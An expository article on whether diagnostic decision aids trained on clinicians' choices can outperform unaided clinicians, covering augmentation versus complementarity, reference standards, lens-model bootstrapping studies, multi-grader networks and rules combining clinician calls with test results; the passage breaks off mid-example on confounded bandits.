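# Can a decision aid that learns from clinicians' choices outdo the unaided clinician? Human-AI complementarity in diagnosis

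## What it means to exceed the unaided clinician

A diagnostic decision aid is a computer program that takes in evidence about a patient, such as an X-ray, a blood test or a medical history, and returns a suggested diagnosis or a probability of disease. Some of these programs, called *learning aids*, learn from the clinicians who use them. Engineers fit a statistical model to the diagnoses that clinicians have recorded, sometimes together with the *outcome*, a later or independent finding, such as a biopsy result, that shows which diagnosis was right. Because a learning aid takes its knowledge from clinicians, it is not obvious how it could make anyone more accurate than the *unaided clinician*, who decides the case without seeing the aid's output.

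In *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) collected 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital, together with the radiologists' reports. They wrote a program that searched the summary of each report for 14 kinds of observation, such as fluid around the lungs, and marked each as present, absent or uncertain. They then trained a neural network to predict those marks from the images. The training used no biopsies, CT scans or later course of illness, so the network learned what Stanford's radiologists tended to write about a given image. In a later experiment, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, the advice came from this model's predictions for 324 Stanford patients. A radiologist with this advice can use both the network's prediction, which is based on the *context* (the recorded evidence that the program can take in),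 and *intuition*, the radiologist's own judgement of the case, which may draw on information that was never recorded.

### Augmentation and complementarity

A decision aid produces *augmentation* if the clinician is more accurate with it than without it. The clinician and the aid show *complementarity* if they are more accurate together than either is alone. Comparing the aided clinician only with the aid alone cannot establish either, because the unaided clinician might have been more accurate still.

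Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, write this in probabilities. Let X be the patient's true state, H the clinician's unaided judgement, A the machine's output and F the final decision. Augmentation requires

$$\Pr(F = X) > \Pr(H = X)$$

and complementarity requires, in addition,

$$\Pr(F = X) > \Pr(A = X).$$

They call complementarity "synergy", as do Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis that found augmentation but no synergy on average. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity in terms of losses (measured errors), so its definition also covers answers given as probabilities.

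The CheXpert study made a different comparison, between its network and three radiologists who each worked alone. The network did better than all three on three of the five findings tested. The radiologists did not see its output before deciding, so the result does not show how useful the network would be as an aid.

An aid can produce augmentation without complementarity. Suppose that, among 100 patients, the clinician and the aid are both right on 62, only the clinician is right on 14, only the aid is right on 18, and both are wrong on 6. Alone, the clinician scores 76 and the aid 80. After seeing the aid's advice, the clinician keeps the correct answer in 13 of the 14 cases where only the clinician was right, but accepts the aid's correct answer in only 2 of the 18 cases where only the aid was right. The clinician's score is now 62 + 13 + 2 = 77. This is augmentation, because it is one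 more than the clinician scored alone, but it is three fewer than the aid scored alone.

These numbers are not far-fetched. In one of seven clinical datasets that Campagner and Cabitza's team analysed, radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans, then saw an aid's answer, then decided. Their accuracy went from 0.76 to 0.77, and the aid's was 0.80. There were 284 readings in which the radiologist's first answer was wrong and the aid's was right, and the radiologist switched in just 46 of them. The seven datasets, all with this order of events, look like this:

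| Task | Clinician alone | Aid alone | Clinician after advice | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 | no |
| Electrocardiograms | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.66 | no |
| Spinal X-rays | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | yes |
| Endoscopy: bleeding | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 | no |
| Endoscopy: small-bowel inflammation | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 | no |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 | yes |
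| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.80 | yes |

Every row shows augmentation and three show complementarity. In those three, the clinicians alone were already slightly more accurate than the aid, which is relevant to when complementarity occurs. The nine-point gain on spinal X-rays is the most striking figure but probably the least reliable, since it comes from seven orthopaedists and a dozen images. In five of the seven studies the researchers simulated the aid, so those figures are much stronger evidence about how clinicians treat advice than about how good real advice is.

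Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, regard augmentation by itself as a low bar. When the machine is more accurate than the person, the person can achieve augmentation by copying every suggestion, and it is then unclear why a person is needed, except for legal and ethical reasons. Those reasons carry a good deal of weight in medicine. Where the law or the hospital requires a clinician to decide, the practical choice is between a clinician with the aid and one without it, and augmentation is the right test. Complementarity matters when using the machine alone is a realistic option.

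### What counts as accurate

All of this assumes that someone can tell which diagnoses were right. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic tests, defines the *reference standard* as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition. It reserves "gold standard" for a reference free of error, which is rare. In the CheXpert test, the reference was the consensus of five radiologists on 500 imaging studies. When the network outscored an individual radiologist, it had agreed with that panel more often. It may well also have been right about the patient more often, but the test could not show that.

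Measured performance can differ greatly between reference standards. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, reviewed 44 studies of software that looks for inflammation at the root tips of teeth. In 34 of them, the reference was either a person's reading of the same image the software received or something the reviewers could not determine. One commercial product family found 92.3% of lesions when the reference was two readers' interpretation of the same radiographs. When the reference was blinded readings of three-dimensional scans, it found 47.9% and clinicians found 65.3%. The two evaluations also differed in size and patients, so the reference standard can't account for the whole difference.

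The review also works out what happens when software simply reproduces its human labels. Suppose readers of a single radiograph catch 27% of the lesions that tissue examination confirms, and the software flags 90% of what the readers flag and 2% of what they pass over. Its true detection rate is then

$$0.90 \times 0.27 + 0.02 \times 0.73 \approx 0.26,$$

although a study using the readers as reference would report 0.90. The calculation assumes that the software responds to disease only through what the readers saw. Real software may pick up some lesions that they missed, or share their blind spots more fully. For a learning aid the problem is acute, because clinicians' readings can be both its training material and its exam.

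Given a reference standard, *sensitivity* is the proportion of people with the condition whom the test, clinician or aid identifies as having it. *Specificity* is the proportion of people without the condition whom it identifies as not having it. Both vary with the kind of patients seen and the tests those patients have already had, as Bossuyt and colleagues stress. *Accuracy* is the share of all cases decided correctly. It is the average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the proportions of people with and without the condition, so it can be misleading. If 5 patients in 100 are ill, a clinician who declares everyone healthy is 95% accurate but has a sensitivity of zero.

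Whether an aid improves clinicians' accuracy can also depend on how common the illness is. Suppose an aid makes clinicians more inclined to raise the alarm, so that sensitivity rises from 70% to 85% and specificity falls from 90% to 85%. In a clinic where half the patients are ill, accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, which is augmentation. In a clinic where a tenth are ill, the same change lowers accuracy from 88% to 85%.

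The second clinic may have no reason to regret the change. Among 1,000 of its patients, the aid leads to 15 more correct diagnoses and 45 more false alarms, or three false alarms for each extra patient found. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, describe a model for ovarian tumours, for which doctors often recommend more extensive surgery once the probability of cancer reaches 10%. That threshold implies accepting up to nine such operations on benign tumours for each one on a cancer. The aid's ratio of three to one is well within that limit. Accuracy counts missed cases and false alarms equally, which is one reason Van Calster's group advises against relying on it.

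An aid that returns probabilities is well *calibrated* if, among patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 turn out to have the disease. *Discrimination* is a separate property, the ability to rank ill patients above healthy ones. It is usually measured by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient receives a higher probability than a randomly chosen healthy one. The ovarian model had an AUROC of 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUROC, but a woman almost certain to have cancer would then fall below the threshold for surgery. A clinician who has to weigh an aid's probability against their own judgment therefore needs the aid to be well calibrated.

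Some measures reward both qualities at once. One is the Brier reward, under which a person or model that states probability p scores 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, used it to reanalyse 8,723 readings from six settings in chest radiography and melanoma diagnosis. In all six, assisted clinicians scored higher than unaided clinicians but lower than the model alone. On melanoma, assisted doctors scored 0.084 higher than unaided doctors and 0.021 lower than the model. Some of the chest X-ray gains were too small to distinguish from zero. Khosravi and Huo also point out that once a hospital has put an aid into service, it sees only the assisted results. To learn what the clinician or the model would have done alone, it has to pay to have the case read again.

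### What the aid learns from, and who decides

Learning aids differ in their training data, and the CheXpert network learned only from clinicians' recorded choices. These records are plentiful but can be hard to interpret, because clinicians hedge. For consolidation, a filling of the air spaces in the lung, the reports held almost twice as many uncertain mentions as positive ones. Counting uncertain mentions as positive rather than negative raised the AUROC for collapsed lung tissue from 0.811 to 0.858 but lowered it for consolidation from 0.932 to 0.899. These differences are rough, since there were only 200 validation studies, but they suggest that "what the clinician chose" is partly the engineer's interpretation.

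Other aids learn from both choices and outcomes, so they can estimate where clinicians go wrong. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) describes a system that pairs a classifier with a "rejector", which sends each case either to the classifier or to a person. Training the two together lets the classifier focus on cases that people often get wrong. Human predictions are in limited supply, so the method collects them only for selected cases.

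An aid can also learn from its users' responses to its advice. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (2023) models the probability that a person will accept a given suggestion, and lets the machine give no advice. Such an aid may withhold a correct suggestion that the user would ignore. It learns about *reliance*, how far the final decision follows the advice, rightly or wrongly.

Studies also differ in who makes the final decision, though in most it is the clinician. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, tested a system that drafts X-ray reports after training on images paired with radiologists' reports. For each of 296 patients at three Chinese hospitals, one junior radiologist edited the system's draft while another wrote a report from scratch, and a senior radiologist then revised and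 finalised both. Expert raters scored the edited reports 4.36 for quality, against 4.12 for those written from scratch, and the edited reports took 18.3% less time. This is a form of augmentation, but better reports don't prove that more patients received the right diagnosis.

Alternatively, a rule can make the decision, using the clinician's judgement as an input. Campagner's team considers very simple rules, such as diagnosing disease only when clinician and machine both do, which limits false alarms and suits rare conditions, or whenever either does, which suits common ones. A rule may also weight the two judgements statistically, or assign the whole case to either the clinician or the machine, as the rejector does and as *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) does based on expected outcomes. This approach can overlap with giving advice. In *OmniMechanism Design for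 Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), a rule decides whether a radiologist receives advice at all, choosing for each chest X-ray between the machine's probability, a radiologist's own, and that of a radiologist who has seen the machine's, with a charge whenever a radiologist takes part.

Advising a person and combining judgements by rule can fail for different reasons. As Steyvers and Kumar emphasise, a person may discount advice or accept it uncritically. A rule avoids that problem, but it can use the clinician's intuition only as recorded, usually as a yes or no or a probability. So a learning aid might outdo the unaided clinician under one method and not the other, even with the same people and software. In the example of the 100 patients, the clinician who saw the advice got 77 right. A rule that always followed the aid would get 80, and a rule that could tell which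 party to trust in each of the 32 disagreements would get 94. Learning a rule like the last one requires outcomes, or a good substitute for them, because records of past choices do not include which ones were correct.

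## How a model of a clinician's choices can beat the clinician

An aid can be more accurate than the clinicians it learned from, even if its training data contain no outcomes, because clinicians are inconsistent. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) reports that when eye doctors graded the same retinal photograph on two occasions, their grades matched only 70.7% of the time. When the two grades differ, at least one must be wrong. A statistical model fitted to a doctor's grades always gives the same answer for the same evidence. If it learns the doctor's general policy without the day-to-day variation, it may do better than the doctor.

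Psychologists were already testing this idea in the 1960s, and Goldberg (1970) describes the procedure in *Man Versus Model of Man*. A *model of the judge* is a statistical model that predicts a person's decisions rather than the true outcomes. To build one, a researcher records the evidence about each patient as numbers, called *cues*, and asks the judge to rate a set of patients from them. A linear regression then gives each cue a weight for predicting the ratings. The weighted sum of a patient's cues replaces the judge's rating. Judgement researchers call this method *bootstrapping*, but it is unrelated to the statistical resampling method of the same name.

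### The lens model equation

Whether the model beats the judge depends on four quantities. The equation that connects them comes from Brunswik's *lens model*, in which the judge views the patient's true state through cues, as if through a lens. In this literature, accuracy means the correlation between judgements and outcomes, not the share of cases decided correctly. A correlation of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

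The calculation uses two linear regressions on the same cues. One predicts the outcome and the other predicts the judge's ratings. Each splits its target into a fitted part, which the cues account for, and a residual, which they do not. Then

$$r = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

where

- $r$ is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the ratings and the outcomes;
- $R_e$ is the predictability of the outcome, the correlation between the outcomes and the best linear formula for them (the *e* stands for environment);
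- $R_s$ is the predictability of the judge, the correlation between the ratings and the best linear formula for them (the *s* stands for subject);
- $G$ is the correlation between the two fitted parts, which is high when the judge's weights rank patients much as the best weights would;
- $C$ is the correlation between the two residuals.

The equation holds because a regression residual is uncorrelated with any weighted sum of the cues, and both fitted parts are weighted sums of the cues. The correlation between the ratings and the outcomes therefore comes only from the correlation between the two fitted parts (the first term) and the correlation between the two residuals (the second). The other factors in each term scale these correlations by the size of each part relative to the whole.

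Now put the model in the judge's place. Its predictions are the fitted part of the judge's ratings, so the cues predict them perfectly. $R_s$ becomes 1, the second term vanishes, and the model's accuracy is

$$r_{\text{model}} = G\,R_e.$$

Suppose that $R_e = 0.7$, $R_s = 0.8$ and $G = 0.95$. The model's accuracy is 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665. The judge's first term is 0.665 × 0.8 = 0.532, a fifth lower because the judge is inconsistent. The second term is $C$ × 0.714 × 0.6, or about 0.43 times $C$. The judge's accuracy is therefore about 0.575 if $C = 0.1$, well below the model's, and about 0.746 if $C = 0.5$, above the model's. The two are equally accurate when $C$ is about 0.31.

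In general, the judge needs a $C$ above

$$C^{*} = \frac{G\,R_e}{\sqrt{1-R_e^2}}\sqrt{\frac{1-R_s}{1+R_s}}$$

to beat the model. The bar rises when the cues predict the outcome well and when the judge is erratic. If the cues in the example were poorer, with $R_e = 0.5$, the bar would fall to about 0.18.

The argument depends on $C$, which measures whether the judge's departures from their own linear rule go in the same direction as the outcome's departures from the best linear rule. If the judge's departures are noise, $C$ is zero and dropping them does not reduce accuracy. If $C$ is positive, they contain valid judgement that the model misses.

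Some of that judgement may be a non-linear use of the cues, as when a clinician takes a test result more seriously in an older patient. A more flexible model could learn this. The rest comes from evidence outside the cues, which no model of the same record can recover, however flexible. A later section discusses how much of this evidence clinicians really have. A high $R_s$ shows only that the judge sticks to a linear rule, which may be a bad one.

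People can seem to outdo a model of their own choices because the model was poorly chosen. Libby asked 43 loan officers which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the firms, and the models of their choices were right about 72%. Goldberg noticed that several of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions. After he rescaled them and refitted the models, 72% of the models were more accurate than the officers they were based on.

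### Goldberg's 29 clinicians

Goldberg tested the idea on a diagnostic task with known outcomes. The cases were 861 psychiatric patients from seven American hospitals and clinics, all clearly diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis. Each had completed the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire that yields a profile of 11 scores. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists each rated every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Goldberg regressed each psychologist's ratings on the 11 scores, then compared the accuracy of the 29 models with that of the 29 psychologists.

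The models were more accurate than the clinicians in 86% of the pairs, but the gain was small:

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Least accurate clinician | 0.14 |
| Average clinician | 0.28 |
| Average model of a clinician | 0.31 |
| Model of the 29 clinicians' averaged rating | 0.33 |
| The 29 clinicians' averaged rating | 0.35 |
| Most accurate clinician | 0.39 |
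| Most accurate model of a clinician | 0.43 |
| Regression on the true diagnoses | 0.46 |

If there are equal numbers of psychotic and neurotic patients, and ratings are bell-shaped with the same spread in both groups, these correlations imply that the average clinician would classify about 61 patients in 100 correctly and the average model about 63. That is a small part of the improvement from the regression that had access to the diagnoses, which would classify about 70 correctly.

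The average values in this study were $G = 0.68$, $R_e = 0.46$, $R_s = 0.77$ and $C = 0.08$. At those values of $G$, $R_e$ and $R_s$, the clinicians needed a $C$ of about 0.13 to match their models. They had some valid judgement that the linear models missed, but not enough to offset their inconsistency. At one clinic the average clinician outscored the average model, 0.20 to 0.13, with $G$ at only 0.24 and $C$ at 0.19. The linear part of the clinicians' policy there was only weakly related to the diagnosis, so applying it more consistently helped little.

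A model can look better than it is when tested on the cases used to build it. Goldberg therefore refitted the models on part of the sample and scored them on the rest. Models built from half the profiles still won 86% of the comparisons on new cases. With a seventh of the profiles (123 cases) they won 79%, and with a tenth (86 cases) 72%. In a separate analysis of the 200 profiles from one setting, models built from just 33 cases won 62%. An aid that copies a clinician evidently doesn't need much data when it has only 11 cues to weigh, though its advantage shrinks with fewer cases.

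Averaging the 29 ratings helped more than modelling a typical clinician, and modelling the average brought no further gain. This is expected if the gain comes from removing noise, because averaging had already removed most of it. Averaging also required 29 psychologists to read every profile, whereas a model needs a clinician's ratings only once, when it is built.

### How general the gain is

Goldberg's study covers only one questionnaire and one distinction. In *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, Camerer (1981) combined the conditions for a model's success with data from many studies, and concluded that bootstrapping improves judgements "slightly under almost any realistic task conditions". Camerer advised that one can apply it blindly where outcomes are missing or vague. Later meta-analyses support the claim of slight improvement more than the advice to apply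 bootstrapping blindly.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, gathered lens model statistics from 259 judgement tasks in 78 papers. The published version (2008) covers 249 tasks from 86 papers. The average judge scored 0.55 and the average model 0.64. The models' advantage was larger when the outcome was more predictable, when the judge was less consistent and when $C$ was smaller, all of which the equation implies. It was also larger when the experimenter gave the judges the cue values than when the judges had to work them out.

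Most of the 259 tasks, however, were laboratory exercises with novices, and experimenters had designed many of them so that there was nothing to know beyond the cues. In the 27 tasks with experts, the average $C$ was 0.17, against 0.03 for novices, and the model's advantage shrank from 0.11 to 0.01. Even 0.01 may be too high, because Karelaia and Hogarth calculated $G\,R_e$ from the same cases that the regressions were fitted to, and they caution that only new cases can really test a model.

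In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) included only tasks close to real decisions and excluded studies that gave the judges feedback. Across 52 tasks from 35 studies, the models beat the judges by 0.07 on average. The average gain was 0.12 over novices and 0.03 over experts. For the 14 medical tasks, it was 0.00 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.12).

Results in medicine vary widely around the average. Nine nuclear medicine physicians estimated the probability of coronary artery disease from patient profiles, and their models outperformed them by 0.07 when the estimates were checked against coronary angiography (X-ray imaging of the heart's arteries). Models of 123 intensive care physicians, who judged the state of patients' circulation from 32 cues, did better than the physicians by 0.05. Models of 40 general practitioners deciding whether to prescribe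 an antidepressant did worse by 0.05, but the standard of correctness there was a guideline expert's opinion. The models that did worst, by 0.14 to 0.19, were of clinicians and students estimating people's IQ from their responses to inkblots, which is not a typical diagnostic task.

Kaufmann and Wittmann also corrected the figures for measurement error and other artefacts, which raised the gain for the medical tasks from 0.01 to 0.35. The corrected figure is a poor guide to what a hospital could expect, because a hospital has to work with the measurements it has. On the uncorrected evidence, a linear copy of an experienced clinician will usually be about as accurate as the clinician and sometimes a little better. The copy can still be worth having where it is much cheaper, but it improves on the clinician only slightly at best.

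There is still a good case that models can beat the less expert judges they learn from. Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving out-of-population prediction*, had 1,440 online participants in the United States forecast the average monthly high temperatures of cities without ever learning the right answers. Models trained on the forecasts were significantly more accurate than the forecasts themselves. The gain was largest for cities in the Southern Hemisphere, which the researchers included as the hardest case because the seasons there are reversed.

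### Whose skill the model contains

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes pointed out that a further comparison is needed to show that a successful model has distilled the clinician's expertise. If the model wins because it captures the clinician's policy, it should beat a linear model with arbitrary weights. Dawes and Corrigan had built 10,000 such models for each of five datasets. They chose the size of each weight at random and fixed only its sign, so that each cue counted in the sensible direction.

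The random models did about as well as the models of the judges. On Goldberg's profiles they averaged 0.30, compared with 0.31 for the models of the clinicians, and a model that weighted all 11 scores equally reached 0.34. When graduate students predicted other students' grades, the judges scored 0.33, their models 0.50, the random models 0.51 and equal weights 0.60. Equal weights beat the models of the judges in all five datasets.

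Dawes's explanation is that predictions barely change when the weights change, so long as the signs stay the same. If X and Y are uncorrelated and equally variable, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at 0.80. The expert chooses the cues and knows which way each one points, but people combine cues badly. So when an aid that learns from clinicians outperforms them on a short list of well-chosen measurements, a hospital should check whether equal weights would have done the same before it concludes that the aid has learned their expertise.

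This deflationary reading doesn't apply to images. A brighter pixel in an X-ray doesn't consistently point toward or away from disease, so adding up pixels with equal weights can't produce a diagnosis. A neural network has to learn from the clinicians' labels both what to look for and how to combine it, so the labels matter much more.

### Networks that learn from many graders

Guan's team first showed that a network can be much more accurate than the labels it learns from. They used a standard collection of handwritten digits, for which the right answers are known. A small network trained on correct labels misread 1.01% of new digits. When the team replaced half the training labels with random wrong digits, the error rose only to 2.29%, and when they replaced 80%, it rose to 8.23%.

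This works because the wrong labels are spread across the other digits. With 80% of labels wrong, a picture of a 4 is still labeled "4" 20% of the time, while each of the other nine digits appears less than 9% of the time. Over thousands of pictures, the correct label is the most common one, and the network learns to predict it. But training on such noisy labels takes far more data. Guan and colleagues calculated that 60,000 labels of this quality contain about as much information as 1,148 clean ones, and in practice about 1,000 clean labels gave similar results.

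Their medical task was to grade diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, on a five-point scale from photographs of the back of the eye. Fifty-four ophthalmologists and senior trainees had graded the 126,522 training images, and most had seen only a small fraction of them. Two doctors gave the same image the same grade just 55.4% of the time. The usual approach is to train the network to predict each image's average grade. This ignores who gave which grade, although some doctors are more reliable than others.

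Guan's network instead predicted each doctor's grade. A shared part of the network processed the image and fed 31 outputs, one for each of the 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 images and one for all the other doctors combined. For a new image, the program averaged the 31 predictions. In a further step, it learned how much weight to give each simulated doctor by comparing a weighted mix of their predictions with the grades of real doctors who had seen the image. The mix left out the simulated versions of those doctors.

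The test set contained 3,547 images, for which three retina specialists had settled the correct grade by discussion. The results were:

| Training method | Wrong grade (five-point scale) | Specificity at 97% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the average grade | 23.83% | 79.60% |
| Predict each doctor, then average | 21.86% | 81.81% |
| Predict each doctor, then take a weighted average | 20.58% | 82.69% |

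The last column concerns a simpler question, whether the disease is bad enough to refer the patient. At the same sensitivity, modelling the individual doctors would prevent false alarms for about three in every 100 people without referable disease. Letting the weights vary from image to image did not improve the results further, though Guan's group suggest it might have helped if the doctors had differed more in skill.

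The table compares three networks, so it shows the value of keeping track of individual graders but not how much a network outperforms a human grader. The digit experiment offers some evidence of that margin, but it is an easier case than medicine because its errors were random by design, while doctors' errors are only partly random.

### The error that copying keeps

How much a copy can gain depends on how the judge's error divides. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) treats a judgement as the sum of the true value, with variance $\sigma_T^2$, a stable bias that depends on the features of the case, with variance $B$, and noise, with variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. If a model reproduces the judge's stable view exactly, accuracy rises from

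$$\frac{\sigma_T}{\sqrt{\sigma_T^2 + B + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{\sigma_T}{\sqrt{\sigma_T^2 + B}}.$$

The model removes the judge's noise but keeps the bias. This is equivalent to asking one judge about the same case infinitely many times, with no memory of earlier answers, and averaging the replies. With $\sigma_T^2 = 1$ and $B = \sigma_\varepsilon^2 = 0.5$, accuracy rises from 0.71 to 0.82 and can go no higher. The formula is optimistic because a real model sees only the cues and will lose some of the judge's valid insight along with the noise.

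Modelling one judge removes random error. Modelling many judges also reduces individual bias, because one doctor's habit of overgrading can cancel another's habit of undergrading, but the bias they share remains. If 40% of the bias variance in the example is common to all the judges, the error variance cannot fall below 0.2 and accuracy cannot exceed 0.91, however many judges are modelled. Goldberg quotes a warning from Cronbach and Gleser, who wrote in 1965 that if judges have "common misconceptions" about the evidence, a model of them will use the same poor strategy.

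A network cannot recognise such errors from the labels alone. If Guan's team had relabelled most of the 4s as 9s, instead of scattering the mistakes, the network would have learned to call a 4 a 9. In the retinal study, simulated doctors got more weight when they agreed with other doctors, so a mistake common to the whole profession would have raised a doctor's weight. The test might not have exposed the mistake either, because the reference grades were also specialists' readings of photographs.

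Dawes recounts a case in which the judges' policy itself was at fault. In a study by Einhorn, expert pathologists coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The ratings had practically no correlation with how long the patients lived. In Kaufmann and Wittmann's data, models of Einhorn's three pathologists were less accurate than the pathologists themselves by 0.01. Yet the coded features did predict survival when a regression took its weights from the survival times instead of the pathologists' ratings.

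## The clinician's choice as evidence alongside the record

A learning aid can keep the clinician's insight, which a copy loses, by treating the clinician's *call* on each new patient, meaning the diagnosis the clinician would give, as one more piece of evidence alongside the blood test and the scan. It uses past outcomes to estimate how much weight to give the call. Severity ratings like those of Einhorn's pathologists would get very little weight, and calls from a clinician who notices things that never reach the record would get more.

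The argument that such an aid will outdo the unaided clinician has five steps.

1. The clinician makes a call on each case, and someone records it before the clinician sees any advice.
2. The aid may use any rule that turns the context and the call into a diagnosis. "Always follow the clinician" is one such rule, and so is every rule that ignores the clinician and uses only the context.
3. The best of these rules is at least as accurate as any of the others. It is therefore at least as accurate as the clinician alone, and as the best machine that works from the same context alone.
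4. The aid can find the best rule from data.
5. The diagnosis that the rule gives becomes the final decision.

Step 3 follows from arithmetic, because if the clinician's own method is one of the candidates, the winner can't be worse than the clinician. The other steps depend on people and data, so they can fail. Step 4 needs outcomes, which are often missing for patients the clinician judged healthy, and step 5 fails when a clinician rejects good advice. Later sections cover both problems.

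The order of events in step 1 matters because a call made after the advice is influenced by it and no longer shows what the clinician would have decided alone. Step 1 also assumes that clinicians give their honest judgment, which is less certain once they know that a rule may overrule them.

Even if every step holds, the conclusion is only "at least as accurate", which allows a tie. The size of any gain depends on what clinicians know that the record lacks and on how good the record is.

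### Four groups of patients

Suppose 1,000 patients fall into four equal groups, one for each combination of test result (positive or negative) and clinician's call (positive or negative). The test result is the only context, and the numbers are invented.

| Context | Clinician's call | Diseased, out of 250 | Clinician right | Context right | Best combined rule right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | 225 | 225 | 225 | 225 |
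| + | − | 100 | 150 | 100 | 150 |
| − | + | 100 | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| − | − | 25 | 225 | 225 | 225 |
| All | | 450 | 700 | 700 | 750 |

A rule gives each group one of two diagnoses, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. One follows the clinician, and four depend only on the context. The best rule gives each group the diagnosis that is right for most of its members, because this diagnoses the most patients correctly in every group and therefore in total. Here, that means diagnosing disease only when the test and the clinician are both positive.

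This rule changes the clinician's diagnosis only when the test is negative and the clinician suspects disease. Of those patients, 150 are healthy and 100 are ill, so overruling the clinician yields a net gain of 50 correct diagnoses. However, the 100 ill patients, whom the clinician would have caught, go undiagnosed. Sensitivity falls from 72% to 50%, while specificity rises from 68% to 95%.

Many hospitals would refuse that exchange, but the argument also works when some errors are worse than others. Suppose a missed case is as bad as three false alarms. The best rule then diagnoses disease in every group whose risk is above 25%, which is all of them except the one where the test and the clinician are both negative. If each false alarm counts as 1 and each missed case as 3, this combined rule's errors total 400, compared with 550 for the clinician alone and 550 for the best rule that uses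 only the test. The rule that got 750 patients right would total 700, so a hospital has to decide how bad each error is before it looks for the best rule.

Suppose instead that 150 patients are ill in the group where only the test is positive, and 75 in the group where only the clinician is. The clinician now gets 625 right and the test gets 775. The best combined rule also gets 775, because it always agrees with the test. This is augmentation without complementarity, because the aid beats the clinician by 150 patients but does no better than the test alone.

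The clinician's call is still informative in this version. Among patients with a positive test, 90% are ill if the clinician agrees and 60% if the clinician does not. Among patients with a negative test, 30% are ill if the clinician suspects disease and 10% otherwise. The call never moves the risk across 50%, so it never changes the diagnosis when missed cases and false alarms count equally. If missed cases counted three times as much, the threshold would be 25%, and the call would change the diagnosis for some patients with a negative test. Using it would then cut the weighted total of errors from 425 to 375. Noise in the test result also affects how much the call matters, as a later section shows for the same patients.

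### When the combination beats both

Among patients with context $x$ and call $h$, the proportion with disease is $p(x,h)$. If all errors count equally, the best rule diagnoses disease wherever $p(x,h)$ is above one half. Ignoring exact ties, two conditions then determine the answer.

- The best rule beats the clinician if, in some group, the clinician's call is wrong more often than right. In symbols, $p(x,+) < \tfrac12$ or $p(x,-) > \tfrac12$ for some context $x$.
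- The best rule beats the context alone if, for some context, the clinician's call changes the more likely diagnosis. In symbols, $p(x,+)$ and $p(x,-)$ are on opposite sides of $\tfrac12$ for some $x$.

Complementarity requires both conditions, but they can hold in different contexts. In the original example, the clinician's call changes the diagnosis among patients with a positive test, whose risk is 90% if the clinician suspects disease and 40% if not. Among patients with a negative test, the clinician's suspicions are right only 40% of the time. In the altered version, the call never moves the risk across one half, so the gain over the test disappears.

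In any one context, a rule can only follow the clinician, always diagnose disease, always diagnose health, or reverse the clinician's call. The best combined rule picks one of these four for each context. If reversing never helps, the rule can beat both parties only by following the clinician in some contexts and overruling the clinician in others. The aid therefore needs to learn from the record which patients the clinician judges well. If the clinician's accuracy and the test's accuracy are both the same for every patient, the aid may do no better than the more accurate of the two.

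### Choices that change the outcome

The clinician's call does not change whether the patient has the disease, so a researcher can score all 16 rules on any past case whose outcome is known.

Treatment is harder because when a doctor sends a patient to intensive care, the hospital learns whether the patient survived there but not whether they would have survived on an ordinary ward. Doctors also tend to send the sickest patients, who may die more often than others even if intensive care helps them. How ill a patient looks is an *unmeasured confounder*, an unrecorded factor that influences both the choice and the outcome.

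If a hidden confounder influenced a choice, the choice is also a clue to that confounder, though researchers usually treat confounders as a nuisance. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, applied this idea to *bandit problems*, in which someone repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payouts.

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with an invented casino. Gamblers arrive at a slot machine and either play it or switch to the one next to it. Without realising it, sober gamblers avoid blinking machines and drunk gamblers prefer them. The owners know this, and their machines can detect both drunkenness and blinking, so they set the payouts accordingly:

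| Gambler | Machine | Inclination | Chance of winning if the gambler follows it | Chance if the gambler goes against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Not blinking | Stay | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | Switch | 10% | 50% |
| Drunk | Not blinking | Switch | 20% | 40% |
| Drunk | Blinking | Stay | 20% | 40% |

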